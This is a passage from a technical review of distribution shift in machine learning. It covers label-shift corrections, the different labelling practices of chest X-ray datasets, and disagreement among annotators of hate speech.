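Here d_Y is the distance between the source and target label frequencies, and d_Z is the distance between the distributions of the represented inputs. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. With perfect matching and frequencies of 10% and 40%, the bound is only about 4.6%, much looser than the direct calculation. In the interval example, d_Y and the bound are both 0, even though the errors add up to 1.

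In experiments with three collections of digit images whose label frequencies differed, a matching method's accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while its accuracy on the source kept improving. A developer without target labels could not have seen directly when to stop.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy based on *generalised label shift*. Under this condition, P(Z|Y) is the same in source and target, even if P(X|Y) is not, where Z is the network's representation of an input X. For example, two collections of handwritten digits may differ in their pixels, but a network that extracts the outline of each digit could represent a 7 from either collection in the same way.

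The method uses the confusion matrix to estimate the ratio of target to source frequency for each class, and updates the estimate throughout training. It looks for the non-negative ratios that best fit the predictions on the target, because inverting the matrix directly is unstable in small samples. It then weights the source examples by these ratios before matching them to the target. If sevens are three times as common in the target as in the source, each seven in the source counts three times. The network can then match the two distributions without representing some other digit as a seven.

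The weights helped most when the label frequencies differed a lot. In 100 tasks made from two digit collections, the weighted version of a standard matching method beat the original every time, by an average of 6.55 points. On four standard groups of tasks with fairly balanced classes, the average gains were between 1.2 and 2.7 points. Removing 70% of the source examples in half of the classes raised these gains to between 5.6 and 9.3 points. In one of these tasks, adapting from synthetic to real images, accuracy was 49.0% without adaptation, 52.9% with ordinary matching, 60.2% with estimated weights and 62.1% with the true weights. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best target accuracy each method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

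Generalised label shift is also hard to verify. A network that represents every input identically satisfies the definition but is useless for classification. Nor can the weights prevent the failure in the interval example. Both labels have the same frequency in source and target, so the correct weights are all 1 and the weighted method is the same as the ordinary one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching is sufficient if, among other things, each label has its own region of the representation, containing that label's cases from both source and target. A developer without target labels has to assume that this condition holds.

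### Tests in which the inputs within each class also change

In practice, label frequencies rarely change without other changes in the data. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus. They therefore tested adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets, drawn from 14 collections of images, text and tables. Within each class, the inputs differed between source and target for natural reasons, such as coming from a different hospital or year, and the researchers changed the label frequencies by resampling the target.

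Most of the methods did better than a model trained only on source data when the label frequencies stayed about the same, but nearly all did worse than that model when the frequencies changed severely. Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method. During training, they balanced the classes in both datasets, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. Afterwards, they estimated the target frequencies and applied the Bayes correction. These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same.

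This result suggests that the correction can be useful even when P(X|Y) changes somewhat, although the proofs no longer apply. Simple methods with the two added steps also did better than the weighted matching methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which often did worse than the source-only model when the frequencies changed severely. Part of the disagreement with the earlier results may come from how the researchers decided when to stop training. Garg and colleagues used source accuracy to decide this for their main results, and they report that the choice of stopping rule changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. For text, no adaptation method beat a source-only model with the Bayes correction. Estimated frequencies also gave worse results than the true ones.

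*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission, income or loan repayment. Source accuracy and the size of the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy. The four tasks with the largest changes in label frequencies also had the largest drops in accuracy, of 11 to 34 points for a well-tuned standard model. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that label shift is hard to repair, but it did not test this.

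The study tested two methods for label shift, which did not close the gap and often lowered accuracy in both source and target. One trains a model to do well on whichever class it handles worst, and the other is an adversarial method meant to withstand changes in label frequencies. Neither received any target data, not even unlabelled inputs or an estimate of the new frequencies, so the study did not test the Bayes correction or confusion-matrix estimation. The results show how little a developer can do in advance without knowing how the frequencies will change.

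The regression behind the 99% is good evidence that changes in P(Y) accompany losses of accuracy in tables like these, but it can't show that correcting the label frequencies would recover the loss. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), whether or not P(X|Y) stays the same. The loan task, for example, separates applicants by a third party's estimate of their risk, so the target applicants differ from the source applicants in more than how often they repay. A new labelling rule would also change P(Y). The regression also has only 15 different values for the change in label frequencies, one for each task, and the researchers chose tasks on which standard models lost accuracy.

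### Pretrained models with no known label frequencies

The Bayes correction requires both the old and the new label frequencies. If a model was trained on labelled source data, the developer can count the old labels. A zero-shot model has no training labels for the task, and people outside the company that trained it may not know how often each class appeared in its pretraining data. Classes that were common in that data can still get inflated scores.

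*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does not need the old frequencies. It labels a whole batch of inputs together, matching the proportions of the labels to an estimate of the target frequencies while staying as close as possible to the model's scores. In the paper's example, a model scores one input 0.4 for class 1 and 0.6 for class 2, and another input 0.1 and 0.9. Classified separately, both inputs go to class 2, but if half of the inputs belong to each class, the first should go to class 1. Given the target frequencies, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points on image tasks and 15.9 points on text tasks.

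Shin and colleagues also prove that OTTER makes the most accurate predictions possible if the model is calibrated and the frequencies are right. The proof works only if the best predictions occur in the same proportions as the labels, which may not be true for ambiguous inputs. In the first section's questionnaire example, 10% of patients at the practice were prediabetic, but the best guess for each patient was "not prediabetic". OTTER would have to label 10% of the patients prediabetic, and most of those labels would be wrong.

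The target frequencies can also be estimated from the zero-shot model's own predictions. In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that CLIP's varied pretraining data probably cover the target inputs, so label shift could be the main remaining problem. Their method raised CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets by 2.5 points with one network and 1.3 with another. But these gains are weak evidence about label shift. The method assumes that all classes were equally common in pretraining. Under that assumption, the Bayes correction would multiply the scores by the estimated target frequencies, but the method's last step divides by them, so it favours classes that CLIP predicts rarely. This can help on a test set with equal numbers of pictures in every class, such as ImageNet's, but it could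 do harm where some classes really are rare.

A model's predictions can be uneven across classes because the model is biased or because the images are imbalanced. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) notes that CLIP gives too little probability to classes with unhelpful names, such as an aircraft variant without its manufacturer. A developer should remove that bias but keep an imbalance that reflects the images. To distinguish the two, the paper's test first adjusts the predictions so that every class has the same total probability. It then re-estimates the labels from the images and checks whether the original imbalance returns.

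In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested a label-free correction under controlled conditions on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options the user chooses. In place of the unknown old frequencies, they used Jev's average prediction on unlabelled examples. They estimated the new frequencies with expectation–maximisation, which applies the Bayes correction with a first guess, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats.

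The correction reduced Jev's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 points on financial text and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating Jev with labelled examples helped much more. The researchers changed only the label frequencies and kept P(X|Y) fixed, so a real change of setting could be harder to correct. Jev's average prediction was a poor substitute for the true label frequencies on the two datasets where the correction helped. Iqbal and colleagues found that moderate label shift did less harm than the calibration error Jev already had without it.

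### Telling a change in prevalence from a change in the images

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make a model worse. Suppose a hospital's new scanner raises the model's false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, while sensitivity stays at 90% and prevalence at 10%. The model now flags 27% of patients. If the hospital uses the old confusion matrix, it will estimate a prevalence of about 21%, and the Bayes correction will raise the risk scores of patients who are no more likely to be ill than before.

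Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a way to separate the two causes without target labels. The software compares new images with a reference set in two ways. It compares the diagnostic model's outputs, which respond mainly to changes in prevalence, and it compares general features of the images, taken from a network trained without labels, which respond more to changes in patients or scanners. If either comparison finds a difference, the software estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match it, and repeats the comparisons:

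- If the image features no longer differ, it reports a prevalence shift.
- If the features still differ, it reports a covariate shift.
- If the features still differ but resampling has removed an earlier difference in the outputs, it reports both.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, using simulated changes in prevalence and real differences in patients and equipment. With 500 new images, the software correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts. With 1,000, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of the mixed cases. Both comparisons were necessary, because on chest X-rays comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, and comparing image features detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence across the datasets.

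The paper defines prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) that preserves P(Y|X). But resampling the reference set by class makes sense only if P(X|Y) stays the same, as in the standard definition of label shift. The software has no category for a new labelling rule and, like any monitor that doesn't use labels, can't detect one that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a winter outbreak began just as radiologists adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, the software could correctly report a prevalence shift, but it would estimate prevalence under the old definition.

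## How far do diagnostic and annotation practices change the labels of medical images?

Several hospitals have published large collections of chest X-rays with labels for the same findings, so researchers can check whether "pneumonia" or "nodule" means the same thing in each. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) used more than 200,000 of these images in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* and concluded that models do badly at a new hospital because the labels have shifted, not the images. Other studies provide much stronger support for attributing the poor performance to the labels than for ruling out the images as a cause.

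### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Most of the images came from four public datasets, and most of the labels came from software that extracts findings from the radiologist's written report.

| Dataset | Hospital | Images used | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 30,000 | software |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 62,000 | physicians for 27%, software for the rest |
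| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 64,000 | software |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 45,000 | software (two programs) |

Cohen and colleagues used the label descriptions to match 18 findings across datasets, though not every dataset had all 18. They trained a standard image network on each dataset and tested it on the others. They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a positive case scores higher than a negative one. They also recalibrated each model on each test dataset, so that a misplaced cut-off could not explain a failure.

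Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion (fluid around the lungs) transferred best. Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) transferred reasonably well. Infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, transferred worst, especially between the NIH and PadChest datasets. For pneumonia, a model trained on the NIH dataset did poorly, and models trained elsewhere did poorly on NIH images but well on the other datasets.

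A model trained on all the datasets beat almost every model trained on a single one, but its training data included images from the same hospital as the test images. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared three models on each dataset: one trained only on that dataset, one trained on all the others, and one trained on everything. They concluded that the third model's good results did not reflect real generalization.

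### Agreement between models and the 90-output network

Two models can have the same AUC and still disagree about individual patients. Cohen and colleagues measured this with kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models trained on the same data from different random starting weights had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, which is about the most one could expect from models trained on different datasets. Models trained on different datasets often agreed far less, particularly on uncommon findings. Some pairs of models disagreed even though both had a high AUC, and others agreed even though both had a low AUC.

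Disagreement between two good models is weak evidence that they learned different definitions. If half of the cases are positive and each model is right about 80% of them, with independent errors, the models will agree on only 68% of cases, a kappa of 0.36, even if they learned the same definition. Agreement between two models that both do badly is more suggestive, because they could share a definition that differs from the test dataset's, although they could also share a mistake.

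Cohen and colleagues then looked for differences inside a single network. It turned every image into 1,024 numbers and had 90 outputs, one for each combination of five datasets and 18 findings. Each output had its own weights for those numbers, so "NIH nodule" and "PadChest nodule" could learn different weights. Two outputs with the same weights would give the same prediction for every image.

With ordinary training, the weights for the same finding generally differed between datasets, although those for cardiomegaly and effusion were somewhat similar. Adding a penalty on the distance between outputs for the same finding brought most of them together, but the outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening did not merge. For these findings, the effect of the training labels outweighed the penalty and kept the outputs separate.

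This is consistent with the hospitals using different labelling rules, but it doesn't prove that they do. If one hospital's equipment makes nodules look fainter, the network may need different weights there even if both hospitals define nodules the same way.

### Did the labels shift or the images?

Cohen and colleagues argue that covariate shift alone does not explain why more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest varied so much. This argument holds only if a change in the images harms all findings about equally, which may not be true. An enlarged heart is still visible in a small or badly exposed image, but a nodule may not be. The researchers had shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and most of the findings that did not merge are small or subtle.

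The images from these hospitals also differ a great deal. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to tell from the pixels alone which of the four datasets an X-ray came from. It was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.993. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Differences in text markers, scanners and image processing probably revealed the source.

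This result may explain why the combined model succeeded. If an image shows which hospital it came from, a network trained on all the hospitals can learn to apply each one's labelling practice, just as the units in a record, mg/dL or mmol/L, could show which clinic's glucose rule applied. The practices then no longer conflict for hospitals in the training data, but the network has no basis for choosing between them at a new hospital.

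Images and labelling software often differ together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained a network on each of the four datasets after pretraining it on ImageNet. These are the average AUCs over eight findings:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
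|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The locally trained model did best in every column. Models transferred fairly well between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but the two datasets share a labelling program and have similar distributions of pixel brightness, so either could be the reason. Edema transferred less well here than it did for Cohen and colleagues, where it was one of the best findings. Its AUC on CheXpert was 0.83 for the model trained on CheXpert and 0.71 for the model trained on NIH data.

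Rafferty and Rajan obtained much worse transfer. One of their networks, trained on MIMIC-CXR, had an average AUC of 0.88 on that dataset and 0.50 on CheXpert, although the same program had labelled both. Different definitions are very unlikely to explain chance-level performance on six findings, including effusion. Their training sets were much smaller than Pooch and colleagues', so their networks may have relied more on peculiarities of one hospital's images.

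Part of the loss can also be recovered without labels from the new hospital. Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained on two datasets and tested on another. Drawing equally from both datasets at every training step, instead of at random from the merged data, raised the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.86. Sampling can't supply the new hospital's label definitions, so this part of the loss had another cause. But the test covered only cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and effusion, which had all transferred at least reasonably well before.

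### One image with two sets of labels

Labelling the same X-rays twice gives much better evidence, because the images and the patients stay the same. Google researchers and the organisers of a Kaggle competition had each relabelled some of the NIH images by hand, and Cohen and colleagues compared the labels. The new labels generally agreed poorly with the original positive ones, and the F1 for pneumonia was only 10%. The two relabelling projects agreed better with each other, with an F1 of 73% for opacity, the only finding they had in common.

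The 10% figure partly measures the difference between "opacity" and "pneumonia". The Kaggle radiologists marked lung opacity, which is any area that looks abnormally dense, and Cohen and colleagues counted each such mark as pneumonia too. By their count, almost a third of the Kaggle images were positive, while only about 0.5% of their NIH images had a pneumonia label. F1 is low whenever one set of positives is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The figure is still a fair warning to developers, who often merge datasets by matching label names in this way.

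Other researchers compared what radiologists see in an image with what the written report contains. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-rays from the images and another group labelled them from the reports. The researchers also ran a labelling program on the reports. The table gives the number of positive cases:

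| Finding | Radiologists viewing images | Radiologists reading reports | Program reading reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 726 |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 240 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 291 |
| Foreign body or device | 186 | 81 | 131 |

Two sets of labels can have similar totals and still disagree on many individual X-rays. The image and report labels differed in 433 of the 1,000 cases on whether the X-ray showed any abnormality. Only about 13 X-rays were positive for cardiomegaly under both. Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to findings that the reporting radiologist saw no need to mention, such as a catheter already in place, an unchanged abnormality or ordinary signs of age. "Cardiomegaly" in a report therefore means something closer to an enlarged heart that matters for the patient's current care.

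Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared labels from images with labels from reports for 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled each image by majority vote, and another radiologist labelled the summary section of each report. The average agreement between the two sets of labels (kappa) was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers treated uncertain labels.

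One cause was that the radiologists had different written instructions. The radiologist reading reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so a report of an enlarged heart did not also count as "enlarged cardiomediastinum", the broader category for a widened central chest. The radiologists viewing images marked every finding separately. In the broader category, 223 of the 500 studies were positive by image and negative by report, and Jain and colleagues think the different instructions explain the mismatch. This is concept shift in the strict sense, because the same X-ray can have a different correct label under each set of instructions.

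Clinical history caused disagreement in the other direction. A radiologist who has seen last week's X-ray may write "decreased edema" about an image in which a colleague without the earlier X-ray sees no edema. The report label was positive and the image label negative in 49 studies for edema and 65 for effusion.

### Pretrained models tested against both kinds of label

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the source of the labels matters for pretrained models. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, once from the images without clinical history and once from the reports alone. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive labels from the images were negative when labelled from the reports, and 40% of the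 positive labels from the reports were negative when labelled from the images.

The radiologists agreed well about what the reports meant, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four most common findings. They agreed less about the images, where kappa ranged from 0.67 for effusion down to 0.15 for atelectasis. For consolidation, the kappa between the two readers of reports was 0.94, but between report labels and image labels it was about 0.22, so careless reading of the reports can't explain the gap. Radiologists often rely on the patient's history to diagnose consolidation, which is more specific than opacity, and without that history some chose the broader term.

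A single radiology report can yield different labels depending on which section is used. Fytas and colleagues had 735 MIMIC-CXR studies labelled separately from the "Findings" section, which describes the image, and the "Impression" section, which interprets it. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31. Switching from one section to the other therefore changes the labelling rule, even if the hospital, patients and radiologist stay the same.

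The researchers tested nine kinds of vision-language model trained on MIMIC-CXR images paired with their reports. They tested these models both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on about 13,000 Cambridge images, with labels that software had extracted from their reports. They also tested ordinary classifiers, some trained on six public datasets together.

For effusion, all the models ranked nearly the same under image labels and report labels (rank correlation about 0.96). For atelectasis, the two rankings of the fine-tuned vision-language models were almost unrelated (0.21 ± 0.22). The best model for atelectasis by report labels came ninth by image labels, and the best model for consolidation by image labels came thirteenth by report labels. Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in AUC between similar models, but average AUC changed too. For consolidation, it was 0.77 under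 image labels and 0.71 under report labels.

These comparisons rule out a change in the images. A pretrained model might still be able to match both sets of labels, because a report label may depend on a fact that the model could have received as an extra input.

### Labelling errors and differences between patients

When software misreads a report, the label is a mistake rather than the result of a different diagnostic practice. The model learns the wrong P(Y|X) either way, but better software can fix the mistake. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this would help much, noting that the two programs used on MIMIC-CXR disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. However, two programs that work in similar ways can make the same mistakes.

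An audit by Rafferty and Rajan suggests that such mistakes are common. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, with 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label in 70 of the CheXpert cases, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. One MIMIC-CXR image was labeled "pneumonia" although its report stated that there was no definite sign of it. The program had apparently found the word and missed the negation.

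The study by Olatunji and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the program counted 240 enlarged hearts and radiologists reading the same reports counted 37. Extraction errors are therefore a large part of the problem in public X-ray datasets, and probably a larger part than Cohen and colleagues allowed for. But they don't explain all of it, because labels also differed widely in the comparisons by Jain and colleagues and by Fytas and colleagues, where radiologists supplied both sets.

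How often a label appears also depends on which patients a dataset includes. Rafferty and Rajan report that MIMIC-CXR has an unusually large share of critically ill patients. In the images they used, 63% of PadChest patients were over 65, compared with 12% of NIH patients. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), 47% of CheXpert images are labelled with lung opacity, compared with 23% in MIMIC-CXR and 4% in VinDr-CXR, which radiologists labelled from the images. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same labelling program, so most of the gap between those two must come from the patients or from what radiologists choose to write in their reports.

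A change in prevalence alone would not affect AUC, because AUC compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how many there are. But a model can score better at a hospital where cases are more severe, even if every radiologist uses the same definition, because large effusions are easier to see than small ones.

### Why annotation shift has no general remedy

Castro and colleagues call concept shift in medical imaging "annotation shift". They say it can occur when health centres use slightly different annotation policies or grading scales, or when senior radiologists label the images at one site and trainees label them at another.

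A model trained on such labels learns the annotators' practice. When that practice changes, neither unlabelled images nor the correction for prevalence can update the model. The remaining options, both mentioned by Castro and colleagues, are to relabel some of the data or to make an explicit assumption about how the practice changed.

Radiologists often judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Suppose that two hospitals label hearts as enlarged using only this ratio, but one uses a cut-off of 0.50 and the other 0.55. A model that estimates the ratio well can be adapted to the second hospital by changing only the cut-off. But if radiologists there also consider the patient's posture, or mention an enlarged heart only when it has grown, the assumption that only the cut-off differs is wrong, and changing it will not reproduce their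 labels.

Revising diagnostic criteria has the same effect within one hospital, as when the ADA lowered its glucose threshold. If a hospital raised its cardiothoracic ratio cut-off for an enlarged heart from 0.50 to 0.55, every patient between the two values would get a new label for the same image. The usual performance measure, AUC, might not change. A model that ranked patients perfectly by this ratio would have an AUC of 1 before and after the revision, even though its yes-or-no answers would become wrong for everyone between the cut-offs.

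Cohen and colleagues used AUC and recalibrated their models on each test dataset, so good transfer on cardiomegaly does not prove that the hospitals use the same threshold for it. None of the X-ray studies described here tested a model before and after diagnostic criteria changed. For such a test, researchers would need to label the same images under the old and new criteria and report errors at a fixed cut-off as well as AUC.

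Researchers studying transfer between hospitals pay less attention to labelling practice than to other problems. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, review more than 82 studies and include concept shift among four basic types of shift. But when they sort the studies by what changed, their categories are scanner, protocol, population, pathology and modality, with none for labelling practice. They list as an open question what a model can carry over when imaging protocols, annotation practices and the mix of diseases all change at once.

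### Should a hospital train on its own labels?

Cohen and colleagues advise against handling differences in practice by fine-tuning a model on labels from the hospital that will use it. They think fine-tuning probably only adapts the model to local biases, which may not match what is really in the images. They would rather treat each prediction as a product of its training data and name it accordingly, for example "NIH pneumonia". Software could then show a doctor the outputs of several models, along with where each came from.

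Pooch and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want each centre to validate a model on the centre's own data, and suggest pretraining on large public datasets, then fine-tuning on a small dataset from the centre's machines.

There is some evidence that retraining a model on local data can help. *Model-to-Data Approach for Deep Learning in Optical Coherence Tomography Intraretinal Fluid Segmentation* describes a model that outlines pockets of fluid in retinal scans. Its developers sent the model to another institution, which retrained it on 400 of its own images from 128 patients. Its outlines then matched those of each of the three local graders significantly better. The model therefore hadn't just learned one grader's habits, though it could have learned habits that all three shared. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the local scans rather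 than to the graders.

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show that a high score on local labels is not evidence of generalization, but they don't show that local fine-tuning does harm. To find out whether fine-tuning makes a model biased, researchers would have to test the fine-tuned model against a standard that doesn't reflect local diagnostic and annotation practices.

Fytas and colleagues come close to such a test. One of the models fine-tuned on labels from local reports ranked first on average across the four common findings, under both image labels and report labels. Training on local reports therefore did not prevent it from recognising what radiologists see in the images. But a hospital that chose its atelectasis model by report labels would have picked one that ranked ninth on image labels.

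Much of the dispute is about what the software is for. Local labels are correct by definition if a hospital wants a draft of the report its own radiologists would write. But a model meant to find disease that those radiologists overlook would learn their omissions from the same labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes a particularly harmful case, in which annotators mislabel images from some groups of patients more often than images from others. A model fine-tuned on such labels would learn the same errors, which would be scored as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

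When the text of the reports is available, software can sometimes translate labels from one practice to another. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a report what radiologists would see in the image, using an image classifier's outputs as training labels. Measured against radiologists' labels of the images, the model's average F1 was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of radiologists who labeled the same reports. In effect, the model had learned what reports tend to leave out. This required paired images and reports to link the two practices.

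Laboratory tests and patient outcomes provide a standard that doesn't depend on radiologists' judgement. Cohen and colleagues name the lack of outcomes as a limitation of their study. A biopsy can settle whether a lung nodule is cancer, and its result doesn't depend on how a hospital words its reports. The label then records the disease that causes the image's appearance, which makes a change in prevalence easier to correct. But no laboratory test can confirm a "lung opacity", because the term only describes how the image looks. Some tests, such as those for glucose, also have disputed cut-offs, and outcomes depend on treatment as well as disease.

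Doctors also decide who gets a test. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesions, which dermatologists send for biopsy only if they look suspicious. Training data drawn from biopsy results alone includes no examples of the lesions that dermatologists dismissed, so local practice still shapes the data even when a laboratory supplies every label.

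## How far do social norms and annotators change the labels of text?

Companies that run social networks and chatbots train software to detect abusive language. The training labels come from annotators, people who read the text and judge it, because no laboratory test can settle whether a sentence is hateful. Two common labels are hate speech, roughly language that attacks people for belonging to a group, and toxicity, a broader term for rude or abusive language. Concept shift occurs here when a sentence's correct label changes because the definition, the instructions or the annotators have changed.

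### One name and several definitions

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets of English text:

| Dataset | Source | What annotators looked for | Share with a harmful label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Twitter | racism, sexism | 32% |
| Davidson | Twitter | hate speech, offensive language | 83% |
| AMI Evalita | Twitter | misogyny | 45% |
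| HatEval | Twitter | hate speech against immigrants and women | 42% |
| TRAC | Facebook | open and covert aggression | 58% |
| Toxkaggle | Wikipedia comments | toxicity and its subtypes | 10% |

The Waseem guidelines are a checklist, and a tweet that uses a sexist or racial slur meets the first criterion. The Davidson guidelines require language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members, and by design they exclude some uses of highly offensive words. A tweet that greets a friend with such a slur is hate speech under the Waseem guidelines but may be merely offensive under the Davidson ones. Fortuna and colleagues could not find any definitions for the Wikipedia comments.

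They also ran Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on all six datasets. It identified hate speech better in the Davidson tweets than in HatEval, and did worse still on the Wikipedia comments, even though the same team developed Perspective and the Wikipedia dataset. The researchers concluded that the datasets define equivalent concepts differently and that most of the datasets are incompatible.

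The written definitions support this conclusion better than the classifier's F1 scores do, because those scores also depend on the texts and the label frequencies, which differ across the six datasets. A program that labeled every message toxic would have an F1 of about 0.91 on the Davidson tweets and 0.18 on the Wikipedia comments.

Relabelling the same texts avoids this problem. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel existing English, French and Greek datasets using a new definition of hate speech. The original English and French labels agreed better with a permissive version of the new labels, which suggests that the original definitions were narrower. More tweets were flagged in the original Greek dataset than after relabelling, as expected, because that dataset was about offensive speech in general.

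### Annotators' beliefs

Labels can also differ when everyone answers the same question. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found social media posts, without giving them a definition. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how some of the answers correlated with their ratings of five posts that were prejudiced against Black people:

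| Belief or trait | Correlation with "offensive" ratings | Correlation with "racist" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Denying racial inequality or resenting minorities | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Valuing the freedom to say offensive things | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Believing that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in people's average "racist" ratings. Race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, so both groups found them very offensive.

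The other study was closer to ordinary data collection. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. The associations were weaker, and only the racist-beliefs scale was still significantly related to both ratings of anti-Black posts.

Annotators differed in which posts they rated as more toxic, not only in how strict they were. More conservative annotators tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, but posts in African American English as more toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that annotators outside the group a post was about gave lower toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Asian people, but higher ones to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A developer could adapt a model to a uniformly stricter group by moving its cut-off, as with the two heart-size thresholds in the previous section, but this won't work when the groups rank the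 posts differently.

### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts. Five annotators in each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. A joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, was labelled hate speech in every country except South Africa. A complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" was labelled hate speech in Australia and Britain but not in Singapore, where many Malays live.

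All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Australia and Britain had the most similar labels, differing on 16.3% of posts, while Singapore and South Africa differed on 26.0%. By the disagreement bound, any classifier given only the post must mislabel at least 13% of posts in either Singapore or South Africa.

Nationality explains only part of these differences. Lee, Jung and colleagues also drew random panels of five from each post's 25 annotations, ignoring country. Two random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, while two countries disagreed on an average of 21.2%. The gap is too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement between two countries would also occur between two mixed panels. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on about 26% of posts, about 7 points above the random level. Some of that excess may reflect recruitment,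 because the researchers used a different company to find annotators in Singapore.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger study, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability was only 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. Annotators in North America and in sub-Saharan Africa agreed noticeably more with people from their own region than with outsiders, but those in and around China did not. A region's majority label can therefore hide much disagreement among its annotators.

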